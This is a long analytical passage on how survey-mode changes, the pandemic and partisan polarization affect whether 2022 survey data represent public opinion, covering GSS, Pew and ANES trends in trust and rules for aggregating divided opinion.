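A recent preprint, *Mode Effects and Temporal Continuity in the General Social Survey*, weights the web respondents of 2022 and 2024, and separately the face-to-face and telephone respondents, to match the demographic totals of the whole sample. This makes the two groups easier to compare. The preprint then compares each group's answers to 143 attitude questions with the average from 2016 to 2018. The face-to-face and telephone answers were closer to that average on 70% of the questions, and the web answers were closer on the rest.

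If the method made no difference, each group should be closer about half the time. Answers to related questions tend to move together, so the 143 questions amount to fewer than 143 independent tests, but a split of 70 to 30 is still hard to explain by chance. This suggests that a jump between 2018 and 2021 in one of these series could easily come from the move to the web. The gap remains after demographic adjustment, but it could still reflect who chooses to answer on the web, rather than a change in how people answer on a screen. Two graduates of the same age, sex and race can differ in how much they trust strangers, and the less trusting one may prefer the web.

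A survey result can be close to earlier results and still be inaccurate. For example, 40% of a public might have attended church every month in 2018 and 37% in 2022. If people exaggerate to interviewers, which adds 8 points, but tell the truth on the web, interviews would find 48% in 2018 and 45% in 2022. A web survey in 2022 would find 37%, which is further from the 2018 interview result but correct.

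| | 2018 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| True attendance | 40% | 37% |
| Face-to-face survey | 48% | 45% |
| Web survey | – | 37% |

The web figure for 2022 is exactly right, although it is 11 points from the old reading and the face-to-face figure is only 3 points from it. The face-to-face surveys get the level wrong in both years but the change right, because the same exaggeration affects both years. Researchers studying trends should therefore prefer face-to-face answers here, while the makers of a snapshot should prefer web answers because they need the level. This advice could be reversed if the web survey missed the most religious people, and the 70% figure does not show whether it did. NORC regards neither method as the correct one.

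The makers of a snapshot would have to choose a method for each question, often without any outside record to check it against. Waiting for later surveys would not restore the old series, because the 2024 survey kept the 2022 changes, according to NORC's *What's New in 2024*.

### Waves that span the pandemic

Another problem with international surveys is that countries run them at different times. Wave 7 of the World Values Survey lasted from 2017 to 2022. The United States (2017), Brazil and Mexico (2018) and Japan (2019) ran their surveys before the pandemic, while Canada and Ukraine ran theirs in 2020 and Britain in 2022. Most countries used face-to-face interviews, but Canada used a web survey. A gap between the American and Canadian figures could therefore reflect a difference between the two publics, three years of events including the start of a pandemic, or the way each country ran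 its survey.

The European Social Survey had relied on face-to-face interviews since 2002. It conducted round 10 in 31 countries between September 2020 and 2022. Twenty-two countries kept interviewing people face to face, while the other nine, including Germany, Poland, Spain and Sweden, asked people to fill in a questionnaire online or on paper. Comparing France with Germany in this round therefore means comparing answers given to an interviewer with answers given in private. Some countries finished before Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, while others were still collecting answers afterwards.

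Austria was another of the nine, and *From Face-to-Face to Push-to-Web* describes a similar move to the web by its national social survey, which has run since the 1980s. Changing the method did not always distort the sample badly. Cabrera Alvarez, Burton and Lynn, in *COVID-19 and mode selection effects in Understanding Society*, studied a British panel that had to suspend face-to-face interviews. Older people, people living alone and those with less education were less likely to respond in 2020, but this changed the make-up of the sample by less than 2 percentage points. Panel members already know the survey and have agreed to take part before, which probably makes them easier to keep than strangers are to recruit.

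### Large movements without a change of method

Survey answers can change even when the method stays the same. Pew has asked members of its American Trends Panel several times whether most people can be trusted. It conducted these surveys entirely online until June 2024, and mostly online with some telephone interviews after that.

| Date of survey | Most people can be trusted |
|---|---|
| February–March 2018 | 57% |
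| November–December 2018 | 52% |
| March 2020 | 53% |
| July–August 2021 | 59% |
| February 2025 | 55% |
| November 2025 | 46% |

Trust fell by 5 points during 2018, before the pandemic and with no change in method. It was 6 points higher in the summer of 2021 than in March 2020, just after the pandemic began. The largest drop, 9 points, came over nine months in 2025. Pew questioned 10,357 people in the last of these surveys, so sampling error can account for only a small part of that drop.

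The order of the questions may also affect the answers. In November 2025 the trust question came right after one about confidence in the future of the American political system, to which 55% answered "not too much" or "none at all". Thinking about politics first may have made some people warier of their fellow citizens, although real events could also have made them warier.

A snapshot made from this series in November 2022 would have used the reading from the summer of 2021, when 59% said most people could be trusted. That is the highest figure in these six Pew surveys, 7 points above the late 2018 figure and 13 points above the latest.

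## Did the pandemic change trust in science and government, and has the change lasted?

Confidence in scientists is an evaluation rather than a value. Pew has the clearest record of it across the pandemic, because it asked its online panel the same question before, during and afterwards. It asked how much confidence respondents had in scientists to act in the best interests of the public.

### Eight readings of confidence in scientists

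*Do Americans Think the Country Is Losing or Gaining Ground in Science?* (Kennedy and Kikuchi, 2026) reports the share of Americans with "a great deal" or "a fair amount" of confidence. It counts people who lean towards a party as its supporters.

| Date | All adults | Republicans | Democrats | Gap between parties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2019 | 86% | 82% | 91% | 9 |
| April 2020 | 87% | 85% | 91% | 6 |
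| November 2020 | 84% | 77% | 91% | 14 |
| December 2021 | 77% | 63% | 90% | 27 |
| September 2022 | 77% | 63% | 89% | 26 |
| October 2023 | 73% | 61% | 86% | 25 |
| October 2024 | 76% | 66% | 88% | 22 |
| October 2025 | 77% | 65% | 90% | 25 |

Pew Research Center (2026) also published the percentage for each answer. The percentages for the two favourable answers add up to within a point of the figures in the all-adult column, which is as close as rounded figures allow.

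Between April 2020 and December 2021, confidence fell by 10 points among all adults, 22 points among Republicans and 1 point among Democrats. Republicans and people who lean Republican made up about 46% of adults in Pew's latest survey, so their 22-point fall lowers the national figure by about 10 points and accounts for nearly all of the decline.

The Republican figure has stayed between 61% and 66% since then. In October 2025 Pew asked only half of its sample this question, so the margin of error for Republicans was about 3.5 points, and much of the movement within that range could be chance. Pew asked the other half about medical scientists and found a similar pattern. Confidence among all adults fell from 89% in April 2020 to 78% in December 2021, and was 79% in October 2025.

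The reading was 77% in both September 2022 and October 2025. A snapshot from January 2019 would have overstated the 2025 figure by 9 points, so 2022 was the better year to choose on this question.

The table doesn't show how the pandemic changed the share of people with "a great deal" of confidence. The change was temporary among Democrats but looks lasting among Republicans. Among Democrats, the share rose from 43% in January 2019 to 55% in November 2020, fell back to 43% by December 2021, and was 44% in October 2025. Among Republicans, it fell from 27% in April 2020 to 13% in December 2021 and was still 13% in October 2025.

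### Was 2019 a normal year?

Calling the Republican fall a level shift assumes that January 2019 was a fair starting point, and Pew's earlier readings cast some doubt on this. Confidence among all adults rose from 76% in mid-2016 to 79% in early 2018 and 82% at the end of 2018. It was one point higher in 2025 than in 2016, so someone comparing only those two years might conclude that the pandemic had just interrupted a period of unusually high confidence.

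Pew also has figures by party back to 2016 on whether people think science has had a mostly positive effect on society, which help to test this.

| Mostly positive effect | March 2016 | January 2019 | February 2021 | November 2021 | October 2023 | October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Republicans | 67% | 70% | 57% | 55% | 47% | 51% |
| Democrats | 72% | 77% | 78% | 76% | 69% | 76% |

Republicans were 16 points less positive in 2025 than in 2016, while Democrats were 4 points more positive. On this question, at least, the Republican decline is more than the reversal of a temporary rise. National confidence in scientists may be back at its 2016 level, but the mix of people who have that confidence has probably changed. Black Americans, for example, were 12 points more confident in scientists in 2025 than in 2016, while White Americans were 2 points less confident.

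There are small signs of recovery. Republicans' confidence in scientists rose by 5 points between 2023 and 2024, and Pew described the overall change that year as a shift away from the pandemic decline. Research!America (2026), a group that campaigns for medical research, reported that 83% of adults had confidence in scientists in January 2026, up from 78% a year earlier. That level is not directly comparable with Pew's, because its question was about whether scientists act in "your" best interest and a different polling company ran the survey. Research!America's single 5-point rise does not outweigh four years of fairly flat readings from Pew.

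### The General Social Survey and the hidden split

Respondents to the General Social Survey say whether they have a great deal of confidence, only some, or hardly any in the people running the scientific community. Pew Research Center noted before the pandemic that, across about a dozen institutions in the survey, confidence in science had been among the most stable since the mid-1970s.

Overall confidence in the scientific community still looked stable in the first results from the pandemic. In 2021, 48% of Americans had a great deal of confidence, about the same as in 2018, because opposite changes in the two parties cancelled each other out. AP-NORC's *Amidst the Pandemic, Confidence in the Scientific Community Becomes Increasingly Polarized* (2022), from a research centre that NORC runs with the Associated Press, showed that the share rose from 51% to 64% among Democrats and fell from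 42% to 34% among Republicans, which widened the gap from 9 points to 30.

Overall confidence then dropped to 39% in 2022. According to AP-NORC's *Major declines in the public's confidence in science* (2023), Democrats' confidence had returned to its pre-pandemic level, while Republicans' had kept falling, to half its 2018 level. NORC had by then recalculated some of its weights, which raised the 2018 figures to 55% for Democrats and 45% for Republicans. With the new weights, the 2022 figures work out to about 53% and 22%.

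Anyone compiling a snapshot in November 2022 would have had only the 2021 results, which showed little or no overall change since 2018 but a 30-point gap between the parties. They could not have known that the rise in trust among Democrats was about to disappear and the fall among Republicans was about to grow.

The 2021 survey was conducted mainly online, which makes its comparison with 2018 less reliable. However, NORC later tested its questions and found this one among those less sensitive to the survey method, and Pew found the same pattern without changing its method.

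*consci*, a documentation page for this question, lists how many people chose each answer in every survey from 1973 to 2024. The percentages below use these raw counts, without NORC's weights, and leave out people who did not know or did not answer.

| | 2016 | 2018 | 2021 | 2022 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A great deal | 42% | 45% | 50% | 40% | 36% |
| Only some | 52% | 48% | 43% | 47% | 51% |
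| Hardly any | 6% | 7% | 7% | 13% | 13% |

The 2022 drop in strong confidence looks less dramatic over the longer run, since the figure had also been about 40% in 1994 and 2008, but the 2024 figure is the lowest in the series. The rise in the share answering "hardly any" is a clearer change. That share had never reached 10% in any survey before 2022, then nearly doubled in a year and stayed near that level. Still, 87% of those who gave an opinion in 2024 had at least some confidence.

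Strong confidence fell by 4 or 5 points between 2022 and 2024 in these counts, but by only 2 points in Pew's surveys. The wording may be one reason for the difference, since people may think better of scientists than of whoever runs the scientific community. The gap between liberals and conservatives on science seems to have stopped growing. *Long term, short term* (2025), a blog post on the 2024 data, found that it was about the same as in 2022, though the gap on medicine was still increasing.

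### Why Republicans and Democrats came apart

*Rapidly diverging public trust in science in the United States* finds that the recent split between liberals and conservatives is wider than any recorded in the General Social Survey since the 1970s. It suggests that the split may mark a lasting change in how Americans see science, though its data end in 2022. Hyde (2026), in *Political polarization of trust in science*, argues that the pandemic-era changes are part of a long-term movement on both sides, with trust and distrust increasing together. That describes 2021 well but the years since less well, because the increase in strong confidence among Democrats faded and only the Republican movement lasted.

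People can also change party without changing their minds about science. Schulman, Druckman and colleagues (2026) found in *Continuity and Change in Trust in Scientists in the United States* that the same groups have trusted scientists less for over half a century, including religious people, rural residents and people without a university degree. Fifty years ago, Republicans trusted scientists more than Democrats did. Since then, many people in these less trusting groups have moved towards the Republican Party, while groups with more trust have moved towards the Democrats.

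This sorting explains much about the slow growth of the gap, but it cannot explain the fall that Pew recorded. Switching parties does not change the national total, which fell by 10 points in 20 months, so many Americans must have lost confidence.

In *The Surprising Truth About Trust in Science*, a feature for *Nature* (Pearson, 2026), the communication researcher Kathleen Hall Jamieson argues that people often object to the policies that follow from science, such as restrictions on what they may do, and not to the science itself. If that fully explained the loss of confidence, confidence should have recovered once the restrictions ended. But by October 2025, more than two years after the end of the international health emergency, Republicans had regained only 2 of the 22 points they lost. Their objection may have begun with pandemic policy, but it has continued since the restrictions ended.

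### Did science fall alone?

Confidence in other institutions also fell. *Trends in US public confidence in science and opportunities for progress* (Lupia, Allison and colleagues, 2024) compared science with other institutions in Pew's surveys and the General Social Survey, and concluded that the decline in confidence in science was real but similar to, or smaller than, the declines for other institutions. The Pew figures below add the two favourable answers for each group, so some may be a point off.

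| Confidence in | April 2020 | October 2023 | October 2025 | Change, 2020–2023 | Share of 2020 level lost by 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| School principals | 83% | 66% | 70% | −17 | 20% |
| Scientists | 87% | 73% | 77% | −14 | 16% |
| Business leaders | 48% | 35% | 36% | −13 | 27% |
| Elected officials | 36% | 25% | 28% | −11 | 31% |
| The military | 83% | 74% | 76% | −9 | 11% |
| Police officers | 78% | 69% | 70% | −9 | 12% |
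| Religious leaders | 63% | 54% | 56% | −9 | 14% |
| Journalists | 48% | 42% | 47% | −6 | 13% |

Confidence in scientists fell by more percentage points than confidence in any other group except school principals, so "similar or smaller" is a generous description. As a proportion of each group's starting level, the decline for scientists was near the middle. Lupia and colleagues' claim that the decline was not specific to science is better supported, because confidence fell in all eight groups.

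The General Social Survey shows much the same result. Between 2018 and 2022, the share of respondents with a great deal of confidence fell by 9 percentage points for science, 7 for organised religion, 6 each for education, the press and major companies, and 5 for medicine. The drop for the press was proportionally larger than the drop for science, because it cut an already small share nearly in half.

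Different groups lost confidence in different institutions. Republicans accounted for most of the fall in confidence in science, but their confidence in organised religion held steady. Confidence in religion fell from 19% to 11% among Democrats and from 24% to 13% among independents. Confidence in education had fallen in both parties by 2021, after months of closed classrooms, and in 2022 it was still 10 points below its 2018 level among Republicans. A snapshot that recorded only a low average for "institutions" would hide these differences.

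### What people still wanted from science

Between 2018 and 2022, the share of Republicans with strong confidence in the people running science halved, but their views on public spending on science hardly changed. In the General Social Survey, 37% of Republicans said in 2018 that the country spent too little on scientific research, compared with 35% in 2021 and 37% in 2022.

Pew's surveys also show broad support for research. In October 2025, 84% of adults called government investment in scientific research worthwhile, up from 81% in September 2022. The 2025 figure was 76% among Republicans and 93% among Democrats. Nearly everyone in both parties thought it at least somewhat important for the United States to lead the world in science.

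Many people doubt that scientists are impartial. Lupia and colleagues analysed a February 2023 survey of 1,638 adults, in which 84% were confident that scientists provide trustworthy information about their subject. But 70% expected scientists not to publish a result that went against the interests of the organisation running the study. NORC's *Americans' Evolving Views on Science* (2025), which repeated older questions from the General Social Survey, found slightly more trust in scientific inquiry than before. It also found less support for federal funding of research without immediate benefits, which fits poorly with Pew's result and suggests that question wording affects the answers.

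These results mostly support treating evaluations and attitudes separately. A system that interpreted Republicans' low confidence in 2022 as a wish for less science would have been wrong about most of the people who reported it.

One attitude towards government did change during the pandemic. Between 2018 and 2022, the share saying that the government should help people pay for medical care rose from 47% to 55% among Democrats and from 15% to 22% among Republicans. The overall share, 40%, was the highest in two decades. People may have been thinking of the pandemic's costs when they answered, in which case later surveys should show a decline, but the increase in both parties could also be the start of a longer trend.

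### Governments gained trust and then lost it

A "rally round the flag" is a sudden rise in support for leaders during a crisis. *Political attitude change over time following COVID-19 lockdown* describes several such rallies in spring 2020. In Denmark, unemployed people expressed more trust in political institutions during the first three weeks of lockdown, although they were among those most exposed to its economic costs. In New Zealand, trust in the government and satisfaction with it rose in the first 18 days. Research on several European countries found that trust in government, satisfaction with democracy and the share of people intending to vote for the governing party all rose.

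The researchers who studied those European countries thought that people had judged the lockdowns to be good and necessary. If so, the increase should last only as long as people think the government is doing well. If it came instead from an instinct to unite against a threat, it would fade as the danger became familiar. Neither explanation gave much reason to expect the increase to be permanent, but most studies covered only the first weeks. *Social and political trust diverge during a crisis* criticises earlier work for concentrating on this initial increase and largely overlooking how people judged their leaders later.

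Weinberg (2022), in *Trust, Governance, and the Covid‐19 Pandemic*, surveyed people in the United Kingdom at the start of the pandemic and again twenty months later. By then, they trusted politicians less, and the change was strongly linked to how well they thought the government had performed.

*Public trust in the Government to control the spread of COVID-19* shows how quickly such judgements can rise or fall. Around New Year 2021, when cases were high and a third national lockdown was about to begin, 27.7% of people in England had a great deal or a fair amount of trust in the government to control the virus. By the second half of March, when cases were low and restrictions were easing, that share had recovered to 44.0%. A snapshot's answer to this question would therefore depend on the month of the survey.

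The pandemic also affected what people said they wanted from democracy. In *A New Democratic Norm(al)?*, Reeskens and Muis (2021) surveyed Dutch people who had answered the European Values Study in 2017. Trust in the government had risen, but people attached less importance to democratic standards and more to strong leadership. They describe the lowered democratic aspirations as temporary. Such a shift is more troubling for a snapshot than a change in trust, because views about how a country should be governed are closer to values than opinions of one cabinet are.

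Other countries did not necessarily follow the same course. *COVID-19 and democracy*, a review of published research, includes a study of Brazil by Avritzer and Rennó, which found that the pandemic did not deepen the crisis of democracy among the public there. Brazil already had a populist president before the pandemic, so it started from a very different position than the Netherlands.

### The American exception

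Pew found that Americans' confidence in elected officials did not rise early in the pandemic. In both January 2019 and April 2020, 36% had at least a fair amount of confidence that elected officials act in the public's interest.

| Date | Confidence in elected officials |
|---|---|
| May–June 2016 | 27% |
| January–February 2018 | 25% |
| November–December 2018 | 37% |
| January 2019 | 36% |
| April 2020 | 36% |
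| November 2020 | 36% |
| December 2021 | 24% |
| September 2022 | 28% |
| October 2023 | 25% |
| October 2024 | 33% |
| October 2025 | 28% |

The question covers officials of both parties and does not mention the federal government, so it is only a rough guide to trust in government. The 12-point fall in confidence between late 2020 and late 2021 may have been a delayed reaction to the pandemic, but confidence had also risen by 12 points over ten months in 2018, with no comparable crisis. Confidence in religious leaders rose by 13 points in the same ten months, so something about the two surveys, such as the questions that came first, may explain part of the jump. Because confidence swings this much in ordinary times, we can't tell from these figures whether the pandemic did lasting damage. The 2022 and 2025 readings are both close to the 2016 reading.

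Confidence in health agencies fell almost at once. *Change in confidence in public health entities among US adults between 2020–2024* reports that 82% of adults had high confidence in the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the national public health agency, in February 2020. By May, when many European governments were gaining public support, the share had fallen to 68%. It was 56% in 2022 and 60% in October 2024, an increase that could be due to chance. Confidence in local health departments and in people's own doctors recovered significantly between 2022 and 2024. The lasting damage was therefore greatest for distant institutions, which had also presented national policy to the public.

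### How far the American pattern travels

Pearson describes a 2022–2023 survey of nearly 72,000 people in 68 countries. Respondents answered twelve questions about scientists' competence, honesty, openness and goodwill, and the researchers combined the answers into a trust score from 1 to 5. The average was 3.62, which the researchers called moderately high, and the United States was in the top third. A single survey cannot show whether trust had changed, but this one makes a worldwide collapse unlikely.

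The political pattern also varied by country. In Canada, Brazil, Italy, the United Kingdom and some other countries, people on the right trusted scientists less than others did. In Indonesia, Malaysia and some others, people on the left trusted them less, or trust had no link with politics. National politics must therefore have contributed to the American split, since living through the pandemic didn't produce the same split everywhere.

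A survey published in April 2026 found that 34% of people in Britain trusted science "a lot", down from 63% in 2020, although 84% still had at least some trust. Strong trust may have been unusually high in 2020, the first year of the pandemic, as it was among American Democrats, so part of the fall could be the end of a temporary rise.

Views of vaccines changed more widely. Pearson reports that people in 52 of 55 countries came to see childhood vaccines as less important during the pandemic. This happened even in countries where general trust in scientists remained high.

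### A mark on one generation

An epidemic's effect on trust could also last among people who lived through it at a certain age and fade among everyone else. It would begin as a period effect and become a cohort effect.

Zhai, Yuan and Zhao (2022), in *The impact of major public health emergencies on Trust in Government*, asked whether people who had experienced SARS, the respiratory disease that spread in 2002 and 2003, reacted differently to COVID-19. Older and younger people might differ in trust anyway, so the researchers used difference-in-differences, which compares the gap between generations across regions that an epidemic affected to different degrees.

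In a simplified example with invented numbers, 70% of people in badly affected regions who remember SARS trust the government, compared with 60% of those too young to remember it. In lightly affected regions, the figures are 66% and 64%. The gap between generations is 10 points in the badly affected regions and 2 points in the lightly affected ones, so the estimated effect is 8 points. This estimate is sound only if that gap would otherwise have been the same in both kinds of region.

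Zhai and colleagues found that COVID-19 significantly reduced trust in government among people who were unborn or in early childhood during SARS, but increased it among people who had lived through the earlier epidemic. The experience of SARS seemed to change how people judged the government's response to COVID-19 nearly two decades later.

The result may not apply directly to other countries. People who remember SARS may have compared COVID-19 with an epidemic that their government eventually contained, and most Americans and Europeans have no such memory. The younger group were also young adults in 2020, and lockdowns may have been especially hard on people that age. The method removes this difference between the age groups only if it was the same across regions. Still, the study makes it plausible that an epidemic can leave generations with different levels of trust.

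A survey of all adults would barely detect such an effect. Suppose that COVID-19 permanently lowered trust by 10 points among people then aged 18 to 25, and that they make up an eighth of adults. The national figure would be just over 1 point lower for decades, a difference smaller than the margin of error of most polls. An effect on children would not show up at all, because someone who was ten in 2020 was still too young for adult surveys in November 2022.

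### What had faded by 2022

The readings before and after 2022 are enough to classify the American series provisionally. "Level shift" here means only that the new level has lasted as long as researchers have measured it, which is two to four years.

| Measure | Before or at the start of the pandemic | Highest pandemic reading | 2022 | Latest | Best description |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Republicans with confidence in scientists | 82% (2019) | 85% | 63% | 65% (2025) | Level shift |
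| Democrats with a great deal of confidence in scientists | 43% (2019) | 55% | 41% | 44% (2025) | Transient shock, over by 2022 |
| Hardly any confidence in those running science (unweighted) | 7% (2018) | 7% | 13% | 13% (2024) | Level shift |
| High confidence in the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention | 82% (February 2020) | 82% | 56% | 60% (2024) | Level shift, perhaps easing |
| Confidence in religious leaders | 57% (2019) | 63% | 53% | 56% (2025) | Transient shock, mostly over |
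| Confidence in school principals | 77% (2019) | 83% | 68% | 70% (2025) | Brief rise, then a partial level shift |
| Confidence in elected officials | 36% (2019) | 36% | 28% | 28% (2025) | Unclear, given the swings before 2019 |

The timing of the survey matters almost as much as the event. A snapshot from April 2020 would have recorded a rise in trust in scientists, school principals and religious leaders that was gone within two years. Pew's September 2022 figures no longer showed this rise, and most were close to its 2025 figures. The increases in trust in government in Europe also seem to have been temporary, though the evidence on how they ended comes mainly from Britain.

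## Was 2022 the peak of partisan polarization?

The data do not show a peak in hostility between Republicans and Democrats around 2022, after a disputed election and the attack on the Capitol. Such a peak would matter because a November 2022 snapshot would preserve the two parties' views of each other at their worst. Affective polarization, the gap between how warmly people feel towards their own party and towards the opposing one, rose for four decades until about 2020. It then stayed near that level, with some signs of a further rise after 2024.

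### The feeling thermometer

The usual measure of partisan polarization comes from the American National Election Studies (ANES), a long-running academic survey of voters. Respondents rate each party on a "feeling thermometer" from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm), with 50 as neutral. The polarization score is the rating of one's own party minus the rating of the other, so a woman who gives her own party 70 and the other party 25 has a score of 45.

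Good Authority's *Americans’ views of the opposite party have declined even further* (2025) reports how people who support or lean towards a party rate the opposing one. In surveys with an interviewer, the average rating fell from 48 in 1978 to 31 in 2016 and 26 in 2024. Some of the early fall may come from a change of wording, because until 1982 the question named "Democrats" and "Republicans" instead of the parties. People's ratings of their own party were almost the same in 2024 (70.1) as in 1978 (70.7), according to University of Arizona's *Party Attitudes*.

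The fall from 31 to 26 suggests that hostility was still growing after 2016, but it is weak evidence about 2022. ANES held no in-person interviews in 2020 because of the pandemic and did not run its main study in 2022. The interviewer-led rating could have dropped to 20 in 2022 and recovered to 26 two years later.

Surveys that people fill in themselves, on the web or on paper, cover 2020, but their ratings of the opposing party are about 6 to 8 points lower than in interviews. Good Authority attributes the difference to people softening their negative views in front of an interviewer. If that is right, ANES underestimated hostility for most of its history.

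### How much of the rise comes from the method?

Tyler and Iyengar (2023), in *Testing the Robustness of the ANES Feeling Thermometer Indicators of Affective Polarization*, checked whether ANES's methods had exaggerated the rise. People who agree to two hour-long interviews about politics may be stronger partisans than most. Tyler and Iyengar therefore recalculated the scores using the General Social Survey's proportions of strong and weak partisans, which reduced the rise between 1978 and 2020 only from 30.9 points to 29.3. They also compared ANES respondents with 1,164 people from a General Social Survey panel who answered the ANES questionnaire after the 2020 election. Partisans of the same strength were about equally polarized in both groups, though this comparison used ratings of the presidential candidates, not the parties.

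Another worry was that answering dozens of political questions might make people more polarized before they reach the feeling thermometer. In May 2022 Tyler and Iyengar randomly assigned 1,000 people to answer either about 40 political questions or questions about phones, leisure and food. The political group was slightly less polarized afterwards, but the difference was small enough to be chance.

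The survey mode mattered much more. In 2012 and 2016, when ANES interviewed some people face to face and surveyed others online, the online scores were 7.9 and 8.8 points higher. ANES had no online respondents before 2012 and no face-to-face ones in 2020, so part of the increase in hostility in a simple comparison of 1980 with 2020 comes from the change of mode.

Tyler and Iyengar removed this effect using 1,747 partisans who had answered online in both 2016 and 2020, and whose scores rose by 9.0 points. From these answers, they estimated that the people interviewed face to face in 2016 would have scored 9.6 points higher in 2020. That estimate puts the rise in polarization between 1980 and 2020 at 18.9 points, compared with 27.1 in the unadjusted series. About 30% of the apparent rise was therefore an artefact, and the rest seems to be real. Both researchers disclose that they had worked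 for ANES, but their result reduces its headline figure.

Their figures also allow a rough comparison of 2020 with 2024. The University of Arizona puts the 2024 rating of the opposing party at 20.6, which is so low that it must include many self-completed answers. Subtracting it from an own-party rating of 70 gives a score of about 50. Using the interviewer-led rating of 26 instead gives 44, assuming people rate their own party about as warmly in interviews.

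| Polarization score | 1980 | 2016 | 2020 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All survey modes together | 24 | – | 51 | about 50 |
| With an interviewer | 24 | about 33 | about 43 (estimated) | about 44 |

Both rows rise steeply until 2020 and then flatten. The figures are too rough for a one-point difference between 2020 and 2024 to be meaningful, so the trend since 2020 is best described as a plateau. The choice of row affects a snapshot more than the choice between those years. Tyler and Iyengar could not say which mode is more accurate, since people may also exaggerate their hostility online.

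### What happened between the elections

Two measurements four years apart could still miss a brief spike. The Polarization Research Lab, a joint project of Dartmouth, Stanford and the University of Pennsylvania, has surveyed about 1,000 Americans online every week since September 2022. Holliday, Iyengar and colleagues (2024) analysed the first year of these surveys in *Uncommon and nonpartisan* and found that affective polarization changed by only one or two points from month to month. Republicans and Democrats were almost equally polarized, with average scores 1.4 points apart.

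*Persistent polarization* (Fasching, Iyengar and colleagues, 2024) found that partisan hostility did not build up during the 2022 midterm campaign and subside afterwards, as researchers had long believed it would. Such a cycle would have made a snapshot taken three weeks after a vote harder to interpret. People who had seen more of the campaign were more polarized both before and after the election, and polarization fell no more among supporters of winning candidates than among supporters of losing ones. Hedrih (2024), in *New research on political animosity reveals an “ominous” trend*, notes that polarization was slightly higher before the vote, though it did not climb as the day approached or drop significantly afterwards. In Annenberg School for Communication's *A New Study Shows That Political Polarization Between Americans Stays Consistent*, Fasching describes the animosity as deeply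 embedded in society and not a short-term response to campaigns.

The 2024 presidential election made little difference either. In *Did the 2024 Election Change American Attitudes About Democracy?*, Holliday, Lelkes and Westwood (2024) compared weekly survey answers from before and after the election and found no change in affective polarization. Republicans became about 5% warmer towards Democrats, though their average rating of Democrats was still only 30.3, and Democrats became about 5% cooler towards their own party.

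This tracking began eleven weeks before ChatGPT's release, so it cannot show whether hostility was higher in 2021. It shows no fall after late 2022, however, so that period is unlikely to have been a peak.

More recent evidence suggests that polarization has risen. The Center for Communication and Civic Renewal's *How Americans' Views Have Changed Under Trump* (2026), based on a University of Wisconsin–Madison panel survey, found that Republicans and Democrats both grew more distrustful of the other party's supporters in their state between autumn 2024 and spring 2026. By the end of that period, only 7% of Republicans trusted the Democrats in their state, and 5% of Democrats trusted the Republicans. The survey measured trust rather than warmth, so its figures cannot be used to extend the thermometer series, and one comparison over 18 months is too little to establish a new trend.

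### Do people mean it?

The share of partisans who rate the opposing party at 0 rose from 8% in 2000 to 40% in 2020, according to Tyler and Iyengar. Fiorina (2024), a political scientist, suspects that many such answers are cheerleading. He gives the example of two friends who support rival teams and would each probably rate the other team's fans at 0. That rating is easy to give and may have little to do with how the friends treat each other.

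Ratings also depend on whom respondents have in mind. *Who Do You Loathe?* finds that partisans feel substantially warmer towards ordinary people in the opposing party than towards its politicians or the party itself, and concludes that ratings of parties vastly overstate the public's animosity. An AI system that took a party rating of 20 as the way Americans feel about their neighbours would greatly overestimate their hostility.

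Some people do act on their dislike. The Washington Times (2026) reports a study by the psychologists Mertcan Gungor and Peter Ditto, in which more than a third of Americans had cut off a friend, relative, colleague or partner over politics. These are self-reports, but losing a friend is a greater sacrifice than rating the other party zero on a survey. People who exaggerate their dislike to support their own party probably inflate the hostility measured by feeling thermometers, but this would explain the long rise only if people had become much more likely to exaggerate.

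### Other democracies did not follow the American path

A snapshot of many countries would not show them all at an unusually hostile moment. Garzia and Ferreira da Silva (2025), in *In-Party Love, Out-Party Hate, and Affective Polarization in Twelve Established Democracies*, combined surveys from 143 elections between 1961 and 2022. Because most of these countries have more than two large parties, they counted each respondent's favorite party as her own and averaged her ratings of the others, weighted by vote share. They report that no other democracy has matched the American increase in polarization, and that most Western publics may be no more polarized than before.

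The feelings behind the gap have changed, though. Ratings of opposing parties trended down in nine of the twelve countries, and ratings of people's own parties in eleven. Suppose a voter once rated her own party 8 and the others 4 on the 0 to 10 scale, where 5 is neutral, and now rates them 7 and 3. Her gap is still 4 points, but her own party has gone from 3 points above neutral to 2 above, and the others from 1 point below neutral to 2 below. Garzia and Ferreira da Silva found this kind of shift in most of the countries. In recent elections in Canada, Greece, Italy, Spain, the United Kingdom and the United States, dislike of other parties outweighed affection for one's own.

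A record of only the gap between people's feelings towards their own party and towards other parties would not show this change. The gap can be the same size in a country where people love their own party and are mildly cool towards the others as in one where they are lukewarm about their own party and dislike the others.

### What a divided public does to a snapshot

Averages cause a similar problem when opinion splits into two camps. Suppose a survey asks how strictly the government should control gun ownership, from 0 (not at all) to 100 (a complete ban). In one country everybody answers 50, while in another half the public answers 10 and half answers 90. The mean is 50 in both, so a snapshot that stored only means would record the same opinion for both countries, even though nobody in the second country holds it.

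The formula from OpinionQA does detect the difference, because it compares whole distributions of answers. Turning one public's answers into the other's means moving every person 40 points on a 100-point scale. A perfect match would score 1, so the two publics score 1 − 0.4 = 0.6.

Keeping the full distribution preserves the information, but an AI system that has to act still needs a rule for turning it into one answer. One rule is to take the mean. A majority rule picks the answer that more than half the public gives. A party-weighted rule averages each party's supporters separately, then combines these averages using fixed weights, which are equal here. The table assumes that in the divided publics, everyone who answers 10 supports one party and everyone who answers 90 supports the other.

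| Rule | Everyone at 50 | Half at 10, half at 90 | 49% at 10, 51% at 90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 50 | 50 | 50.8 |
| Majority | 50 | Tie | 90 |
| Party-weighted | 50 | 50 | 50 |

The majority rule gives people in the larger camp exactly what they want, but the answer would drop from 90 to 10 if 2 people in 100 changed sides. Few polls are precise enough to show which camp is larger, because a 2-point lead is within the margin of error. If developers froze the result, the chance make-up of one sample could permanently determine the answer.

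The mean and the party-weighted rule are stable, but they produce a compromise that nobody chose. In the evenly divided public, every policy from 10 to 90 is on average 40 points away from what people want. A policy of 50 is 40 points away from what everyone wants, while a policy of 90 satisfies half the public and is 80 points away from what the other half wants. Choosing between those outcomes requires a judgement about fairness that survey answers don't provide.

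Weighting by party would also return 50 if each party were evenly divided within itself, which is a very different political situation. It is also unclear how this method should count people who support neither party. According to the University of Arizona, they made up about 13% of respondents in two surveys of Arizona adults and were much less polarized than partisans, with an average score of 35.7 compared with 62.5 for Democrats and 56.3 for Republicans.

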